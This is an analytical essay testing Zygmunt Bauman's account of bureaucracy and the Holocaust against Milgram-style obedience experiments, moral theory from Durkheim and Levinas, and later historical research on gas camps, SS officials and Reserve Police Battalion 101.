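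Economists have studied the person above the transmitter, who wants something done and can get somebody else to do it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had participants divide money repeatedly with a passive recipient. Some divided it themselves, while others hired an agent to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Agents earned money by being chosen and could lose clients if they gave too much away, so the participants who hired them could get a selfish result without ordering one.

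Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012) suggests that one reason people delegate a decision is to avoid punishment for it. A participant could give four people five points each, himself included, or give nine each to himself and a colleague and one each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the colleague. Seventeen per cent of participants delegated when the two recipients could not retaliate, and 55 per cent did when one of the recipients could punish by deducting points. If the colleague then chose the unequal division, recipients aimed most of their punishment at him, not at the participant who had delegated.

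Much of the delegation in Zurich seems to have been an attempt to avoid punishment, since people delegated far more often when they expected someone to hold them to account. This complicates Bauman's picture of officials who sincerely believe that someone else is responsible. But the principals in Hamman's experiments took more through agents than they did directly, even though nobody could punish them. Perhaps they wanted to think well of themselves. In both cases the sums were small, and keeping too much money is very different from killing.

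The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has tried to measure how following orders affects people's sense of agency, the feeling that one is the author of an action and its effects. People tend to judge the interval between a voluntary movement and its result to be shorter than it was, and many psychologists use the size of this error as an indirect measure of that feeling. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2016), pairs of women took turns as agent and victim. The agent pressed a key that could take a small sum of money from the other woman or give her a painful electric shock, and a tone followed a fraction of a second later. Agents judged the interval to be longer when the experimenter told them which key to press than when they chose freely, and their brains responded more weakly to the tone.

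Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard later studied people who give orders, in *Only Giving Orders?* (2018). They found that commanders, too, showed a weaker sense of agency when somebody else carried out their instruction than when they acted themselves. If that holds generally, an order can weaken the sense of agency of both the person who gives it and the person who carries it out. By the same reasoning, an intermediary, who neither chooses the act nor performs it, should feel even less agency, which would help explain the behaviour of Kilham and Mann's transmitters.

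Some researchers dispute the measure because they think the shortened interval reflects a belief about cause and effect, or an expectation about timing, more than a feeling of authorship. Caspar's experiments also cannot show that people with a weaker sense of agency would choose to do more harm, because the agents under orders were not left to choose for themselves.

### Did the participants obey, or did they believe in the experiment?

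The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and the scientific work he stood for, and stopped when they came to identify more with the learner. They call this engaged followership, and they reject the premise that participants gave up their responsibility to an authority. *Working Toward the Experimenter* (Reicher, Haslam and Smith, 2012) compares this explanation with historical research on officials who actively tried to further their leaders' goals.

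Social psychologists and students read descriptions of 15 of Milgram's conditions and estimated how far each would lead a teacher to identify with the experimenter or the learner. Milgram's participants had obeyed more in the conditions that the raters thought would lead them to identify with the experimenter. However, the raters were guessing about people they had never met, and the psychologists may have remembered some of the results.

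Alexander Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney then compared the experimenter's standard prompts. Since they could not repeat the shocks, they asked people to pick insulting words for increasingly likeable groups. The University of Queensland (2014) reported that the most successful prompt was an appeal to the value of the science, not an order. If people were simply submitting to authority, the sharpest command should have worked best. The task was much milder than Milgram's, but his transcripts contain similar cases, such as Braverman's statement that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it".

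The participants described by Reicher and colleagues went on because they thought their work was for something good. This is a serious problem for Bauman's use of Milgram, since Bauman's official does not ask what his work is for. Their account still allows for an effect of distance. A learner in the same room is easier to identify with than one behind a wall, so engaged followership predicts the same decline in obedience that Bauman explained by proximity. The wall may increase obedience by sparing the participant a sight that would make him recoil, as Bauman's account implies, or by leaving the experimenter as the only person in the room whose aims he shares. Milgram's design can't separate these explanations.

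Milgram's archives give a more basic reason for doubt. Recordings show that the experimenter often went well beyond his four scripted prompts, and Milgram's notes suggest that participants found some conditions hard to take seriously. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Gina Perry and colleagues published a follow-up analysis that Milgram's assistant had made but Milgram had left out. It found that participants who fully believed the learner was in pain were more likely to defy the experimenter. Participants may well have found it easier to doubt the pain of a learner behind a wall than that of one sitting beside them. If so, some of the extra obedience in the hidden-learner condition came from people who suspected that nobody was suffering, and it isn't evidence that distance weakened their restraint.

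Newer work has not settled the question. Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's study in 2009, and Miller, in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, considers the obedience rate Burger found comparable to Milgram's. Burger stopped participants at 150 volts to protect them. Alan Elms, who had been Milgram's research assistant, objected that this removed much of the stress that had made the original findings interesting. Burger also kept the learner in the next room, so his study does not test the effect of distance, which matters for Bauman's argument.

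### Russell's link to bureaucracy

By the 1990s, many scholars had concluded that Milgram's experiments were too unlike the Holocaust to explain it. Mandel (1998), in *The Obedience Alibi*, complained that Milgram had never analyzed the relation between the two in a scholarly way. Other critics pointed out that the German perpetrators had heard years of propaganda, often despised their victims, sometimes volunteered or went beyond their orders, and rarely showed remorse.

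The sociologist Nestar Russell accepts these differences and looks for the resemblance in how Milgram designed the experiment. Milgram wanted from the start to "maximize obedience", because a low rate would have surprised nobody. He first considered having participants pledge to obey and then hit someone. He later replaced the blows with a machine, the pledge with a scientific purpose and a screen with a wall, and each change made it easier for people to continue. He also divided the work. He instructed the experimenter, the experimenter pushed the participant, and the participant shocked the learner. Assistants handled the 780 participants in sixty-minute slots. Russell sees this as instrumental rationality, for which he uses Weber's term "formal rationality".

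He finds the same trial and error among the commanders of the mass shootings. In Poland in 1939, firing squads faced their victims and then had to handle the bodies. In the Soviet Union, the killers began to stand people at the edge of a pit so that the bodies fell out of sight. Then they began to make the victims face away so that no shooter had to meet their eyes. Later, the Germans gave much of the shooting to local auxiliaries.

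Russell's comparison provides some evidence for a premise that Bauman had only assumed, that most people recoil from the sight of a victim. Two very different organisers, each wanting other people to inflict harm, found that the sight of the victim hindered this. But recoiling is not always a moral response. Russell reports that most of the Germans who refused to shoot did so out of physical revulsion, while nearly all of Milgram's refusers said that what they were doing was wrong. He considers these to be different obstacles to the same goal. The difference matters for Bauman because hiding the victim may completely remove the revulsion without removing a moral objection.

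The comparison is less persuasive as evidence about bureaucracy, because trial and error is common to most organised work. Russell's own introductory example is Henry Ford's assembly line. His evidence also lends some support to Reicher and Alexander Haslam. Milgram had to convince his assistants that causing severe stress to innocent people was worthwhile, so he told them that the research would help to conquer the "disease" of destructive obedience. The assistants were the people in the laboratory who most resembled officials, and they seem to have understood and shared the purpose of their work.

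### From an hour to a career

The experiments best support Bauman's premise that people's aversion to harming others restrains them only weakly unless they perceive the harm and regard it as their own doing. The evidence on perception comes from Milgram's placing the victim behind a wall. The evidence on whether people regard the harm as their own doing comes from his participants who only read out the words and from Kilham and Mann's transmitters. The premise that members of an organisation think someone else must answer for the result has weaker support, because the delegation experiments can't easily distinguish people who believe this from people who hope others will believe it. None of these studies tested whether pride in good work or seeing people as numbers displaces moral concern.

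The experiments also left out the case Bauman considered most dangerous, that of someone like his steel manager, who need never think of bombs. Milgram's experimenter told every participant that the learner would receive shocks, even if some doubted it. The experiments therefore apply, at most, to people who know about the harm and take part anyway.

Milgram acknowledged "enormous differences" between his laboratory and a war, but thought that they might not matter if the essential relationship was the same. He rightly expected an experimenter to have less power than a general, who can punish disobedience, but a laboratory also has ways of producing obedience that an office lacks. Milgram's participants had to decide within minutes, alone, on the word of an expert who told them that the shocks were painful but not dangerous. Haslam and Perry (2014) note that the participants had no chance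 to find allies, as people under pressure outside a laboratory can. When Milgram supplied two allies who refused to continue, only 4 of 40 participants went to the end. An official had colleagues to talk to and time, often years, to think about what he was doing and perhaps ask for a transfer.

Over the same years, however, he might get used to the work, come to depend on the salary and hear each new measure justified as a small addition to the last. An organisation's membership also changes over time as some people leave and others stay, whereas Milgram assigned ordinary people to their places and measured them once. Russell describes how Himmler allowed men who could not bear the shootings to be replaced, which happened fairly often, and how the units gradually came to consist of men who could bear them. Selection of this kind can fill an organisation with indifferent people even if the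 work itself changes no one.

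## Is morality removed, or replaced by another morality?

Bauman's claim that technical responsibility replaces moral responsibility assumes that the official had some moral responsibility to lose. A man who had never cared what happened to Jews could join the motor pool without losing any. In his seventh chapter, Bauman argued that people feel responsible for those near them before any society teaches them to, and that organisations suppress this feeling.

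### Durkheim and Levinas

Bauman was arguing against Émile Durkheim (1858–1917), a founder of sociology. Durkheim thought that human nature has two opposed sides, a selfish one that belongs to the body and a moral one that comes from society. In his view, a newborn is egoistic, and education has to add a second being who can live a moral life. He wrote that without language, science, art and moral beliefs, man falls "to the level of brutishness" (quoted in Dawson, 2017, *Morality as Rebellion*).

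Bauman objected that if every moral standard comes from society, nobody has a standard for calling a whole society bad. He also thought the Holocaust refuted this theory, because the people who hid Jews were defying their society while the officials who deported Jews were conforming to it. Following Arendt, he concluded that a theory of morality has to explain how someone can have a duty to resist what everyone around him accepts.

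Bauman found his alternative in the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995). Levinas held that I am responsible for another person before I have any other relation with them. I never agreed to this responsibility, and it doesn't depend on whether the other person would do the same for me. It comes with encountering what Levinas called the face, the other person's presence as someone who can make a claim on me. The encounter doesn't settle exactly what I should do.

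Bauman took the idea that responsibility arises from nearness to another person and applied it to society. If the idea is right, responsibility should weaken as distance grows. He compared this to optical perspective, in which objects look smaller the further away they are. On this view, anything that separates an official from the people his work affects also weakens his responsibility towards them.

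Bauman called this source "pre-societal". Dawson, following the sociologist Keith Tester, explains that the impulse requires another person's presence but does not depend on the customs or institutions of any particular society. Bauman did not mean that anyone had ever lived outside society.

Levinas's work may not support all the claims Bauman based on it. Levinas was writing about what I owe another person, and he didn't use "nearness" to mean physical closeness. Bauman needed the psychological claim that people usually feel this responsibility when they are close to someone and feel it less when they are not. Dawson says that morality comes "before" society as an ideal and not as an earlier event, which makes the idea easier to defend as philosophy but less useful for explaining how officials behaved. The sociologist Shaun Best objects that Bauman's moral person interprets the other's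 needs for himself, and so ends up seeing a type of person and not a unique individual. If so, Bauman's moral person does some of the same categorizing as an office.

Bauman was also unfair to Durkheim. Dawson points out that *Postmodern Ethics* (1993) argues against Durkheim throughout but refers directly to his writings only twice. Durkheim wrote that we may have a duty to combat outdated moral ideas, and he publicly defended Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer whom the French army had wrongly convicted of treason. Durkheim thought that rebels appeal to ideals their society holds but does not live up to. A follower of Durkheim could therefore say that Germans who hid Jews were acting on what their parents, schools and churches had taught them before 1933. The existence of these rescuers does not show that their morality had another source.

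Bauman's account of bureaucracy requires only that officials already have some concern for other people when they come to work, whether they were born with it or learned it at home. He needs Levinas for the larger claim that social organisation as such works against morality.

### Adiaphorization

Bauman called this suppression *adiaphorization* in his lecture accepting the Amalfi prize for the book. Later editions include the lecture. Adiaphorization makes an action count as neither good nor evil. The term comes from the Greek *adiaphoron*, which the Stoics and later Christian theologians used for something morally indifferent. Brzeziński (2022), in *Liquid Modernity and the Holocaust*, quotes Bauman's statement that organisation "does not promote immoral behaviour" and does not promote good either.

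The lecture, part of which Tuleikytė (2016) quotes, lists three ways of producing this effect. An organisation can move the consequences of an action "beyond the reach of moral impulse", as in the chain of tasks described earlier. It can exclude some people from moral consideration. Or it can break a person up into separate traits, so that nobody deals with the whole person. In a deportation, for example, one office might handle a family's flat, another its savings and another its places on the train. Dawson quotes a peacetime example that Bauman had given in 1988, in which people who would despise themselves for wanting others to be poor can happily want lower taxes.

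Bauman now attributed adiaphorization to all social organisation, and in his later books he found it well beyond government offices. *Carnival and cruelty*, a First Things review of one of these books, describes four types of modern person, the stroller, the vagabond, the tourist and the player, who treat other people as sources of sensations and avoid commitments to them. In 2000, Bauman wrote of "adiaphorization mark two". Brzeziński explains that the bureaucratic version had required close supervision and constant regulation, whereas the new one worked through disengagement. People who consider themselves wholly responsible for their own lives may conclude that others are too, and that helping them would be insulting. In *Moral Blindness* (2013), written with Leonidas Donskis, Bauman argued that people had begun to treat one another as consumers treat goods.

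These extensions weaken the original explanation somewhat. If close supervision and the lack of it have much the same moral result, perhaps the real cause is separation from other people, and bureaucracy is only one way of separating them. But Bauman may also have stretched the word to cover any failure to care.

The word "adiaphorization" is also ambiguous in another way. In the lecture, it means a change in the status of an action, while Ohaekwusi, in *Bauman on Moral Blindness*, describes it as a kind of insensitivity in people. An office can treat a deportation list as ordinary paperwork while the typist who prepared it goes home ashamed. The action has then become neutral for the office, but the typist hasn't become insensitive to it.

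### Killing at close range

In much of the killing, the killers were within a few metres of their victims. If responsibility arises from nearness, these men should have been the least able to kill.

Bauman could reply that he meant social as well as physical nearness. He argued that Germans distinguished the Jew next door, whom they knew to be a decent person, from "the Jew as such", whom they were ready to hate. Many of them disliked the violence of Kristallnacht, the pogrom of November 1938. Dismissals, expropriation and removal from the neighbourhood aroused much less opposition, and gradually left Germans with only the abstract image of the Jew. On this account, the policemen who later shot Jews beside pits were physically close to them but saw them as members of a category who had long since stopped being anyone's neighbours.

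This explains fairly well how men could shoot strangers. But it becomes circular if the only evidence that the victims were socially distant is that they were killed. A separate test is whether people harm those they know personally, and the results are mixed. Few of Milgram's participants continued to the highest shock when the learner was a friend or relative, but in the Holocaust and in later genocides some people murdered neighbours they had known for years.

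Bauman could also have taken the more modest position that the moral impulse might survive in a killer as distress without stopping him, just as someone who turned a Jewish family away from his door for sensible reasons could still be ashamed of it. Dawson notes that Bauman denied that people are essentially good and called them "morally ambivalent". But on this view, nearness makes killers feel worse without necessarily making them refuse, so a bureaucracy that keeps victims out of sight mainly reduces its staff's suffering.

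### Whether the officials could have judged otherwise

Best argues more broadly, in *Agency and structure in Zygmunt Bauman's Modernity and the Holocaust*, that Bauman leaves people no room to decide anything. In his reading, rationalisation determines what Bauman's officials do, and their own reasons play no causal part. Bauman adopted Milgram's idea of an agentic state, in which a person sees himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes. Best replies that even following a rule takes judgement, because an official has to interpret it and decide whether it applies to a particular person. He also finds it contradictory for Bauman to attribute a moral impulse to everyone and then describe social processes that prevent people from acting on it.

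Best's main example is Bernhard Loesener, a "Jewish expert" in the Interior Ministry who drafted the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which deprived German Jews of citizenship. Loesener later wrote that he had considered the laws "an outrage every minute of the two days it took to draft them". He claimed to have defined "Jew" as narrowly as he could, against party experts who wanted to include anyone with one drop of Jewish blood. He took credit for the separate status of people with two Jewish grandparents and for exempting some mixed marriages, an exemption that he said had saved 100,000 people from deportation. He left the ministry after learning of the mass murder, and the Gestapo eventually arrested him for sheltering an officer involved in a plot against Hitler.

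Loesener wrote his account after the war, when he had good reason to present himself as a secret opponent of the racial laws he had drafted. Best reports that Cornelia Essner, though a critic of his claims, valued the memoir as a source. If the memoir is truthful, working in the office never stopped Loesener from judging his work morally. He still drafted the laws, carefully carrying out instructions he disapproved of, much as Weber's official would, and he acted on his conscience by narrowing the definition. His case therefore counts against the idea that bureaucracy stops people from making moral judgments, but it supports Bauman's view that an office can use people whatever they think.

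Bauman's own book also contains a reply to Best. Near the end he wrote that people can be pressed to put their own survival above moral duty, but "one cannot be forced to do it", so they can't pass the responsibility to whoever applied the pressure. According to Dawson, Bauman thought that societies make some choices more likely than others. On this reading, his thesis is about how many people comply, and each of them could still have refused. Best therefore overstates Bauman's determinism, but the charge has some basis, because Bauman did write in *In Search of Politics* (1999) that people who live under rules imposed by others "are not autonomous". The passage about survival also concerns people who knew they had a choice to make, so it offers little help with officials who never noticed that they had one.

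Best's objection is harder to answer in the case of those who refused. If everyone has the same moral impulse and an office suppresses it in most of its members, something must explain why the suppression fails in the rest. Bauman had found no social characteristic that rescuers shared, and he fell back on individual conscience. He borrowed Levinas's figure of the saint, who follows his responsibility to the end whatever the pressure. His sociology therefore explains obedience but not refusal. Durkheim would at least have suggested asking what the refusers had learned and from whom.

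### Duty, comradeship and race

Some scholars think that the perpetrators kept making moral judgments and had come to believe that the persecution was right. The historian Claudia Koonz argued in *The Nazi Conscience* (2003) that the Nazis had a conscience of their own, which limited moral obligation to the ethnic community. Best draws on several writers with similar views. Peter Haas describes an ethic "that conceives of good and evil in different terms", and Wolfgang Bialas writes of an "ethnic conscience". Didier Pollefeyt goes furthest, claiming that the perpetrators acted "precisely because they were ethically sensitive".

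Best describes this ethic as a morality of self-control in the service of a racial community. It placed Jews outside the community, so a German owed them nothing. If he felt pity or remorse when he harmed them, he was supposed to master the feeling, and doing so counted as a sacrifice for his people. Himmler said much the same to SS generals at Posen in October 1943. He praised them for remaining decent after seeing hundreds of corpses lying together, and he called the killing a duty to the German people. He added that nobody had the right to take even a watch or a cigarette from the dead for himself. Himmler would hardly have needed to give this speech if his audience had regarded killing as morally neutral.

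The documents already discussed contain traces of the same outlook. Ohlendorf's excuse for not resigning was loyalty to his men, a moral reason, though grotesque in the circumstances. Becker wanted to protect the Germans who unloaded the vans. Both men recognised obligations to comrades, but not to the people Ohlendorf's unit and Becker's vans killed.

There is better evidence for what the leaders wanted Germans to believe than for what officials believed. Hans Hefelmann, who helped to organise the murder of disabled people from an office in Hitler's private chancellery, testified in 1964 that he had never doubted that he "acted correctly", legally or in matters of humanity. He was a desk official, so his testimony is useful against Bauman, but he was also a defendant, and it suited him to say he had thought his actions lawful. In August 1941, Hitler halted the central programme for killing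 disabled patients after protests, although the killing continued less openly. Best takes this as a sign that Germans did not accept everything the regime did. It also suggests that many of them still applied the old rules to people they considered their own.

Even Himmler had doubts about how far the new morality had spread. In the same speech he said that the SS would never talk about the extermination in public. Secrecy had practical benefits, since victims who knew might resist and foreign governments might protest, but a regime that trusted its people to approve would have had less to hide from them. His praise of hardness also assumed that his men felt a reaction they had to overcome. Bauman also assumed that people are capable of this reaction, but his clerk never has it, while Himmler's ideal SS man has it and is proud of overcoming it.

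Bauman's best answer to Koonz and the others depends on a distinction from his later work. *Moral, pravila i (moralna) odgovornost* (Mićić, 2025) explains that Bauman used "ethics" for a code of rules that society imposes and "morality" for the immediate responsibility one person feels for another. In these terms, the Nazis had an ethics, and it suppressed morality, as Bauman thought codes often do. Calling their code a morality would concede Durkheim's claim that whatever a society approves is moral.

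That answer works if the question is whether the perpetrators were right. But Koonz and Haas were describing what the perpetrators believed was right, and people can act on false beliefs. Bauman's choice of words therefore does not affect the claim, as an account of motives, that another morality had taken over.

### What changes in the thesis

Bauman had already partly conceded the point. In his remarks on the official's honour, he wrote that denying the authority of private conscience becomes "the highest moral virtue". An official who considers discipline a virtue still thinks morally, but he has come to believe that he owes his superior obedience and good work, and that this outweighs anything he owes the people named in his files.

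This ethic of the office differs from the racial ethic that Koonz and Best describe, although one man could hold both. Discipline requires no particular view of Jews. An official who had only the office ethic would organise emigration or murder as instructed and stop when told to. A convinced racist would be more likely to exceed his orders and might resent an order to stop. Bauman's theory predicts disciplined officials, so every official who pushed for more killing than his superiors asked for is a difficulty for it.

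If officials had adopted either ethic, Bauman's premise that the desire to work well absorbs concern for the people affected needs revising. Officials may instead keep some of that concern but override it because they think they have a stronger duty. Technical responsibility then has moral weight of its own for the officials who accept it, and "adiaphorization" is the wrong word for what happened to them, since they think their actions are good rather than morally neutral.

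The removal of morality is still a reasonable description of what happened further from the killing. A railway clerk who moved wagons without asking what was in them did not need a theory of race, or even much devotion to duty, to regard his timetable as morally neutral. Bauman's remedy looks most promising for an official like him, because seeing the people in the wagons might make him think about what he was doing. Someone who already believed that hardness towards Jews was a virtue would only gain an opportunity to practise it by seeing them.

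## Does the history of the killing fit the account?

The railway clerk who moves wagons without asking what is in them fits Bauman's account almost perfectly. How much of the Holocaust the account explains depends partly on how many of the perpetrators were like the clerk. Bauman took most of his factual claims about the perpetrators from historians writing before 1989, and those claims can now be checked against later research.

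### How the victims died

Following Hilberg, Bauman held that most participants worked at desks. Nobody has counted the participants by their distance from the victims, but historians have good estimates of how the victims died. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) gives the following estimates in *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*, using German records and prewar and postwar population figures.

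| How they died | Jewish victims |
|---|---|
| At the five killing centres, mostly by gas | about 2.7 million |
| In mass shootings and related massacres | about 2 million |
| In ghettos, labour camps and concentration camps, from deprivation, disease and brutality | 800,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Elsewhere, including riots, individual executions and forced marches | at least 250,000 |

About a third of the victims died in shootings and massacres at more than 1,500 places in eastern Europe. According to the Illinois Holocaust Museum's *The Holocaust by Bullets*, 3,000 men of the Einsatzgruppen followed the army into Soviet territory, and local helpers joined the shootings.

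These figures don't refute Hilberg, who was writing about participants, not victims. Even a shooting needed people elsewhere to supply trucks and ammunition. But an account based on distance leaves out the men who did a third of the killing.

The killing centres fit Bauman's picture better. The historian Yitzhak Arad, writing for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI), describes the three camps of Operation Reinhard, the murder of the Jews in the part of occupied Poland that the Germans called the General Government. Each camp had 20 to 35 Germans in command, 90 to 130 guards whom the SS had recruited mainly from captured Soviet soldiers and trained at Trawniki, and 700 to 1,000 Jewish prisoners who did the physical work. Roughly a hundred Germans were therefore enough to run all three camps at any one time, and by the USHMM's figures about 1.5 million Jews died there. Many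 more people worked in offices and railway stations, sending victims to the camps without ever going there themselves.

For the staff, however, the work was not remote. The Treblinka Museum names two SS men who were responsible for the gas chambers and notes that all the Germans in the camp had to carry whips. Bauman's image of a killer who merely empties a sack of chemicals through an opening in a roof comes from Auschwitz, but the Operation Reinhard camps used engine exhaust.

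The journey to the camps also began with violence at close range. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) describes how the men who cleared a ghetto drove people from their homes with whips and clubs, shot those too frail to walk, and packed the wagons until the doors would hardly close.

The shootings also began before the gas camps. Arad dates the decision to kill all the Jews in Soviet territory to July or August 1941 and argues that carrying it out showed the Nazi leaders that they could kill millions. Bauman's summary of the twisted road goes from the Madagascar scheme to the end of Jewish emigration in October 1941 without mentioning these shootings. If Arad is right, the planners of the gas camps were partly following the example of the shootings, and distance from the victims cannot explain how the mass murder began.

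### Why the Germans turned to gas

Bauman thought the SS turned to gas to put the victims out of the killers' sight. Becker's letter about the gas vans is some evidence for this motive, and two SS officers described it after the war. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, a senior commander, said he had watched a shooting with Himmler near Minsk in August 1941 and told him that the men in the firing squad were finished for the rest of their lives. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, wrote in prison that he had dreaded mass shootings and was relieved when gas became available. Both men had reason to present themselves as troubled by bloodshed. Becker's letter is better evidence because he wrote it during the killing, to a superior who wanted the vans to work.

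But doctors in the so-called euthanasia programme had been gassing disabled Germans since early 1940, well over a year before the mass shootings in the Soviet Union, so the method did not originate as a relief for the Einsatzgruppen. When Hitler halted the central programme in August 1941, its experienced staff became available. According to Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial authority, they took leading positions in planning, building and running Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. The SS already had people who knew how to kill with gas, and this may have mattered as much as the psychological strain on the shooters.

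Arad also gives practical reasons for the camps. They could kill thousands of people a day, and they were cheap because their builders could get wood, bricks, engines and fuel nearby. They were easier to keep secret than shootings outside a town. Most people went to the gas chambers believing they were going to the showers, so a few guards could control a large transport.

The shortage of men mattered especially in 1942. Browning points out that at least three-quarters of the Holocaust's victims were still alive in March of that year, and that about the same proportion were dead eleven months later. The Germans killed these people while the war in Russia was still undecided, and they diverted almost no military resources to do it. Shooting took far more men. In November 1943, according to the Jewish Museum in Prague's *Operations Reinhard and Erntefest*, the Germans used almost 3,000 SS men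 and police to kill more than 42,000 Jews around Lublin in Operation Harvest Festival.

By then the gas camps had been operating for more than a year, so gas had not replaced shooting. The massacre at the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942 is even stronger evidence. The railway line to Sobibor was out of service, and Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader in Lublin, was impatient to resume the killing, so his police shot the Jews there. If sparing the killers had been his main concern, he could have waited until the line reopened.

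Even in the gas camps, the Germans spared themselves mainly by making Jewish prisoners dispose of the bodies. This is a brutal form of Lachs's mediation of action, but the intermediaries were captives whom the SS also meant to kill.

### Whether the SS kept zealots out

Later research contradicts much of Bauman's claim that the SS kept zealots out of the killing units and otherwise used whatever staff it had. In *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted 2024), Browning cites Hans-Heinrich Wilhelm's finding that the Reich Security Main Office put considerable time and effort into choosing officers for the Einsatzgruppen. He also cites Gitta Sereny's conclusion that someone must have taken special care in choosing which 96 of the euthanasia programme's roughly 400 staff went to the death camps. The Einsatzgruppen trained for two months before the invasion, and SS leaders visited them to give speeches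 about the coming "war of destruction", so the SS was not relying on routine alone.

Careful selection doesn't show what kind of men the SS wanted, however. Michael Wildt's *Generation des Unbedingten*, a study of the leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, is more informative. According to Arndt's (2007) review, *Knowing No Limits*, Wildt examined the lives of 221 leaders from a staff of about 3,000. Two-thirds had been too young to fight in the First World War, and two-thirds had been to university, where many had absorbed far-right and antisemitic ideas. They wanted to put those ideas into practice, and some moved between desks in Berlin and commands in the Einsatzgruppen.

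Wildt found that their office also differed from the bureaucracy Bauman described. It kept changing its structure as the war and the genocide required, and it avoided bureaucratic rigidity. Its head, Heydrich, warned his men that they would fail in their historical duty if they were "too objective and too humane". He thought that too much of the objectivity Weber expected of officials might lead his men to spare people.

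Wildt thinks the men needed an institution free of legal restraint as well as their beliefs, and that when they lost that institution in 1945, most of them settled into ordinary careers in West Germany. The publisher's description of the English translation, on The Portobello Bookshop's page for *An Uncompromising Generation*, says that none of them at first envisioned the systematic annihilation of the Jews and that they became radicalised. Bauman was therefore right that the institution mattered, but this one gave people who already had an ideology the power to act on it.

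The historian Yaacov Lozowick reached a similar conclusion about Eichmann's department in *Hitler's Bureaucrats*. He argued that Eichmann and his colleagues knew exactly what they were doing, believed in it, and showed far more initiative than their jobs required. This is a serious problem for Bauman because these men worked at desks, where his theory should apply best. Pride in doing a job well might explain some of their initiative, but not why they wanted this particular work to succeed.

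Letters from late 1941 show both technical reasoning and ideology in the same administration. Heinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic region, asked Alfred Rosenberg, the minister responsible for the occupied Soviet territories, whether he was to kill all the Jews regardless of the economy, when the army needed skilled workers for its arms industry. The reply, which Menschenfreund (2010) quotes in *The Holocaust and the Trial of Modernity*, was that "no economic consideration whatever" would count in principle. Bauman would expect an official to ask, as Lohse did, about the economic effects of the killing and not whether it was wrong. But the reply ruled out the kind of calculation that, according to Bauman, had led officials to choose extermination. Menschenfreund also cites the historian Saul Friedländer's judgement that the murder cost the German war economy more than the Germans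 gained from the victims' property.

The evidence also gives little support to Bauman's claim that the SS consistently punished personal gain. Himmler kept Globocnik in Lublin despite Globocnik's record of corruption. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Leading Nazis in Sobibor*, the Germans at Sobibor lived in great comfort on what they took from their victims, and about half of them were on leave at any time.

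None of this proves that the typists and file clerks in the Reich Security Main Office shared their superiors' convictions. Wildt's 221 men made up about 7 per cent of the staff. Discipline and habit may explain the behaviour of many of the others. Bauman's theory would then explain the subordinates but not the people who directed the genocide.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The policemen who shot the Jews of Józefów are the hardest case for Bauman, because they killed at close range and their commander let them refuse. They belonged to Reserve Police Battalion 101, which had about 500 men, most of them from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany. Their average age was 39, so they had grown up before Hitler came to power. More than 60 per cent were from the working class, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi party. Browning reconstructed what they did from interrogations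 of 210 of them in the 1960s and early 1970s.

The battalion drove to Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived, early on 13 July 1942. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes as he told his men to pick out the young men for labour and shoot the women, children and old people. He then said that any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it could step out. One man did. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others then stepped out too.

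A reserve lieutenant had asked for other work the day before. More men dropped out once the shooting began, or stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. The rest killed about 1,500 people. In one company, each policeman walked into the forest with the person he was to shoot. Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers.

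He says explicitly that neither the division of the work nor routine can explain what happened that day. Fear of punishment does not explain it either. Kitterman's *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988) describes a widespread wartime belief that a man could be killed for refusing an order, but Trapp had just removed any such fear. According to Browning, nobody in hundreds of postwar trials could document a single case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the dire punishment defendants claimed to have feared.

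Browning gives most weight to conformity. The battalion would have to shoot these people even if some men stepped out, so a man who refused was leaving an unpleasant job to his comrades. He also risked isolation in a foreign country where he had nobody else to turn to. Most of those who declined said they were too weak to kill rather than that killing was wrong, which would have reproached everyone who stayed.

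This pressure hardly figures in Bauman's five steps. Feeling responsible to one another was enough for the men at Józefów to kill, whether or not they believed that someone else was responsible for the deaths. That feeling is closer to the ethic of comradeship in Ohlendorf's testimony than to pride in technical work.

Some details of the day do support Bauman. Trapp told his men that the orders came from the highest authorities, then spent the day in the village complaining about those orders. He used the distance that his rank gave him. No witness remembered seeing him where the shooting took place, and his men resented this.

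Familiarity with the victims sometimes mattered too. One policeman learned that the second person he was about to shoot was a German mother from Kassel, there with her daughter, and he asked to be relieved. The lieutenant who had refused in advance later said he had known many Jews through his business. But several other men also remembered Jews from Hamburg and Bremen at Józefów, and Browning does not suggest that all of these men stopped shooting.

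The months that followed are better evidence for Bauman. The battalion mostly cleared ghettos and loaded people onto trains to Treblinka. Trawniki men usually did the worst of the violence while the Germans surrounded the ghetto, and others did the killing, out of sight. When questioned by prosecutors, the men could not hide their horror at Józefów, but they spoke of the deportations with detachment and often said, "I was only in the police cordon there." Browning calls this "stark testimony to the desensitizing effects of division of labor".

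Another of his explanations is that after Józefów nothing seemed so terrible. The men had become used to killing before others took over most of it, so nobody can separate the effect of habit from that of the division of labour. Their testimony is also weakened by the fact that they were suspects in a murder investigation, and so had a reason to say they had stood in a cordon rather than shot someone. According to the USHMM, fourteen of them went on trial in 1967 and five received prison terms.

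Still, the difference in how the policemen remembered the two kinds of work resembles Milgram's finding about participants who only read out the words. The men in the cordon didn't have to do the killing themselves, but they could see and hear the people they were deporting, so distance in Bauman's literal sense can't explain their detachment.

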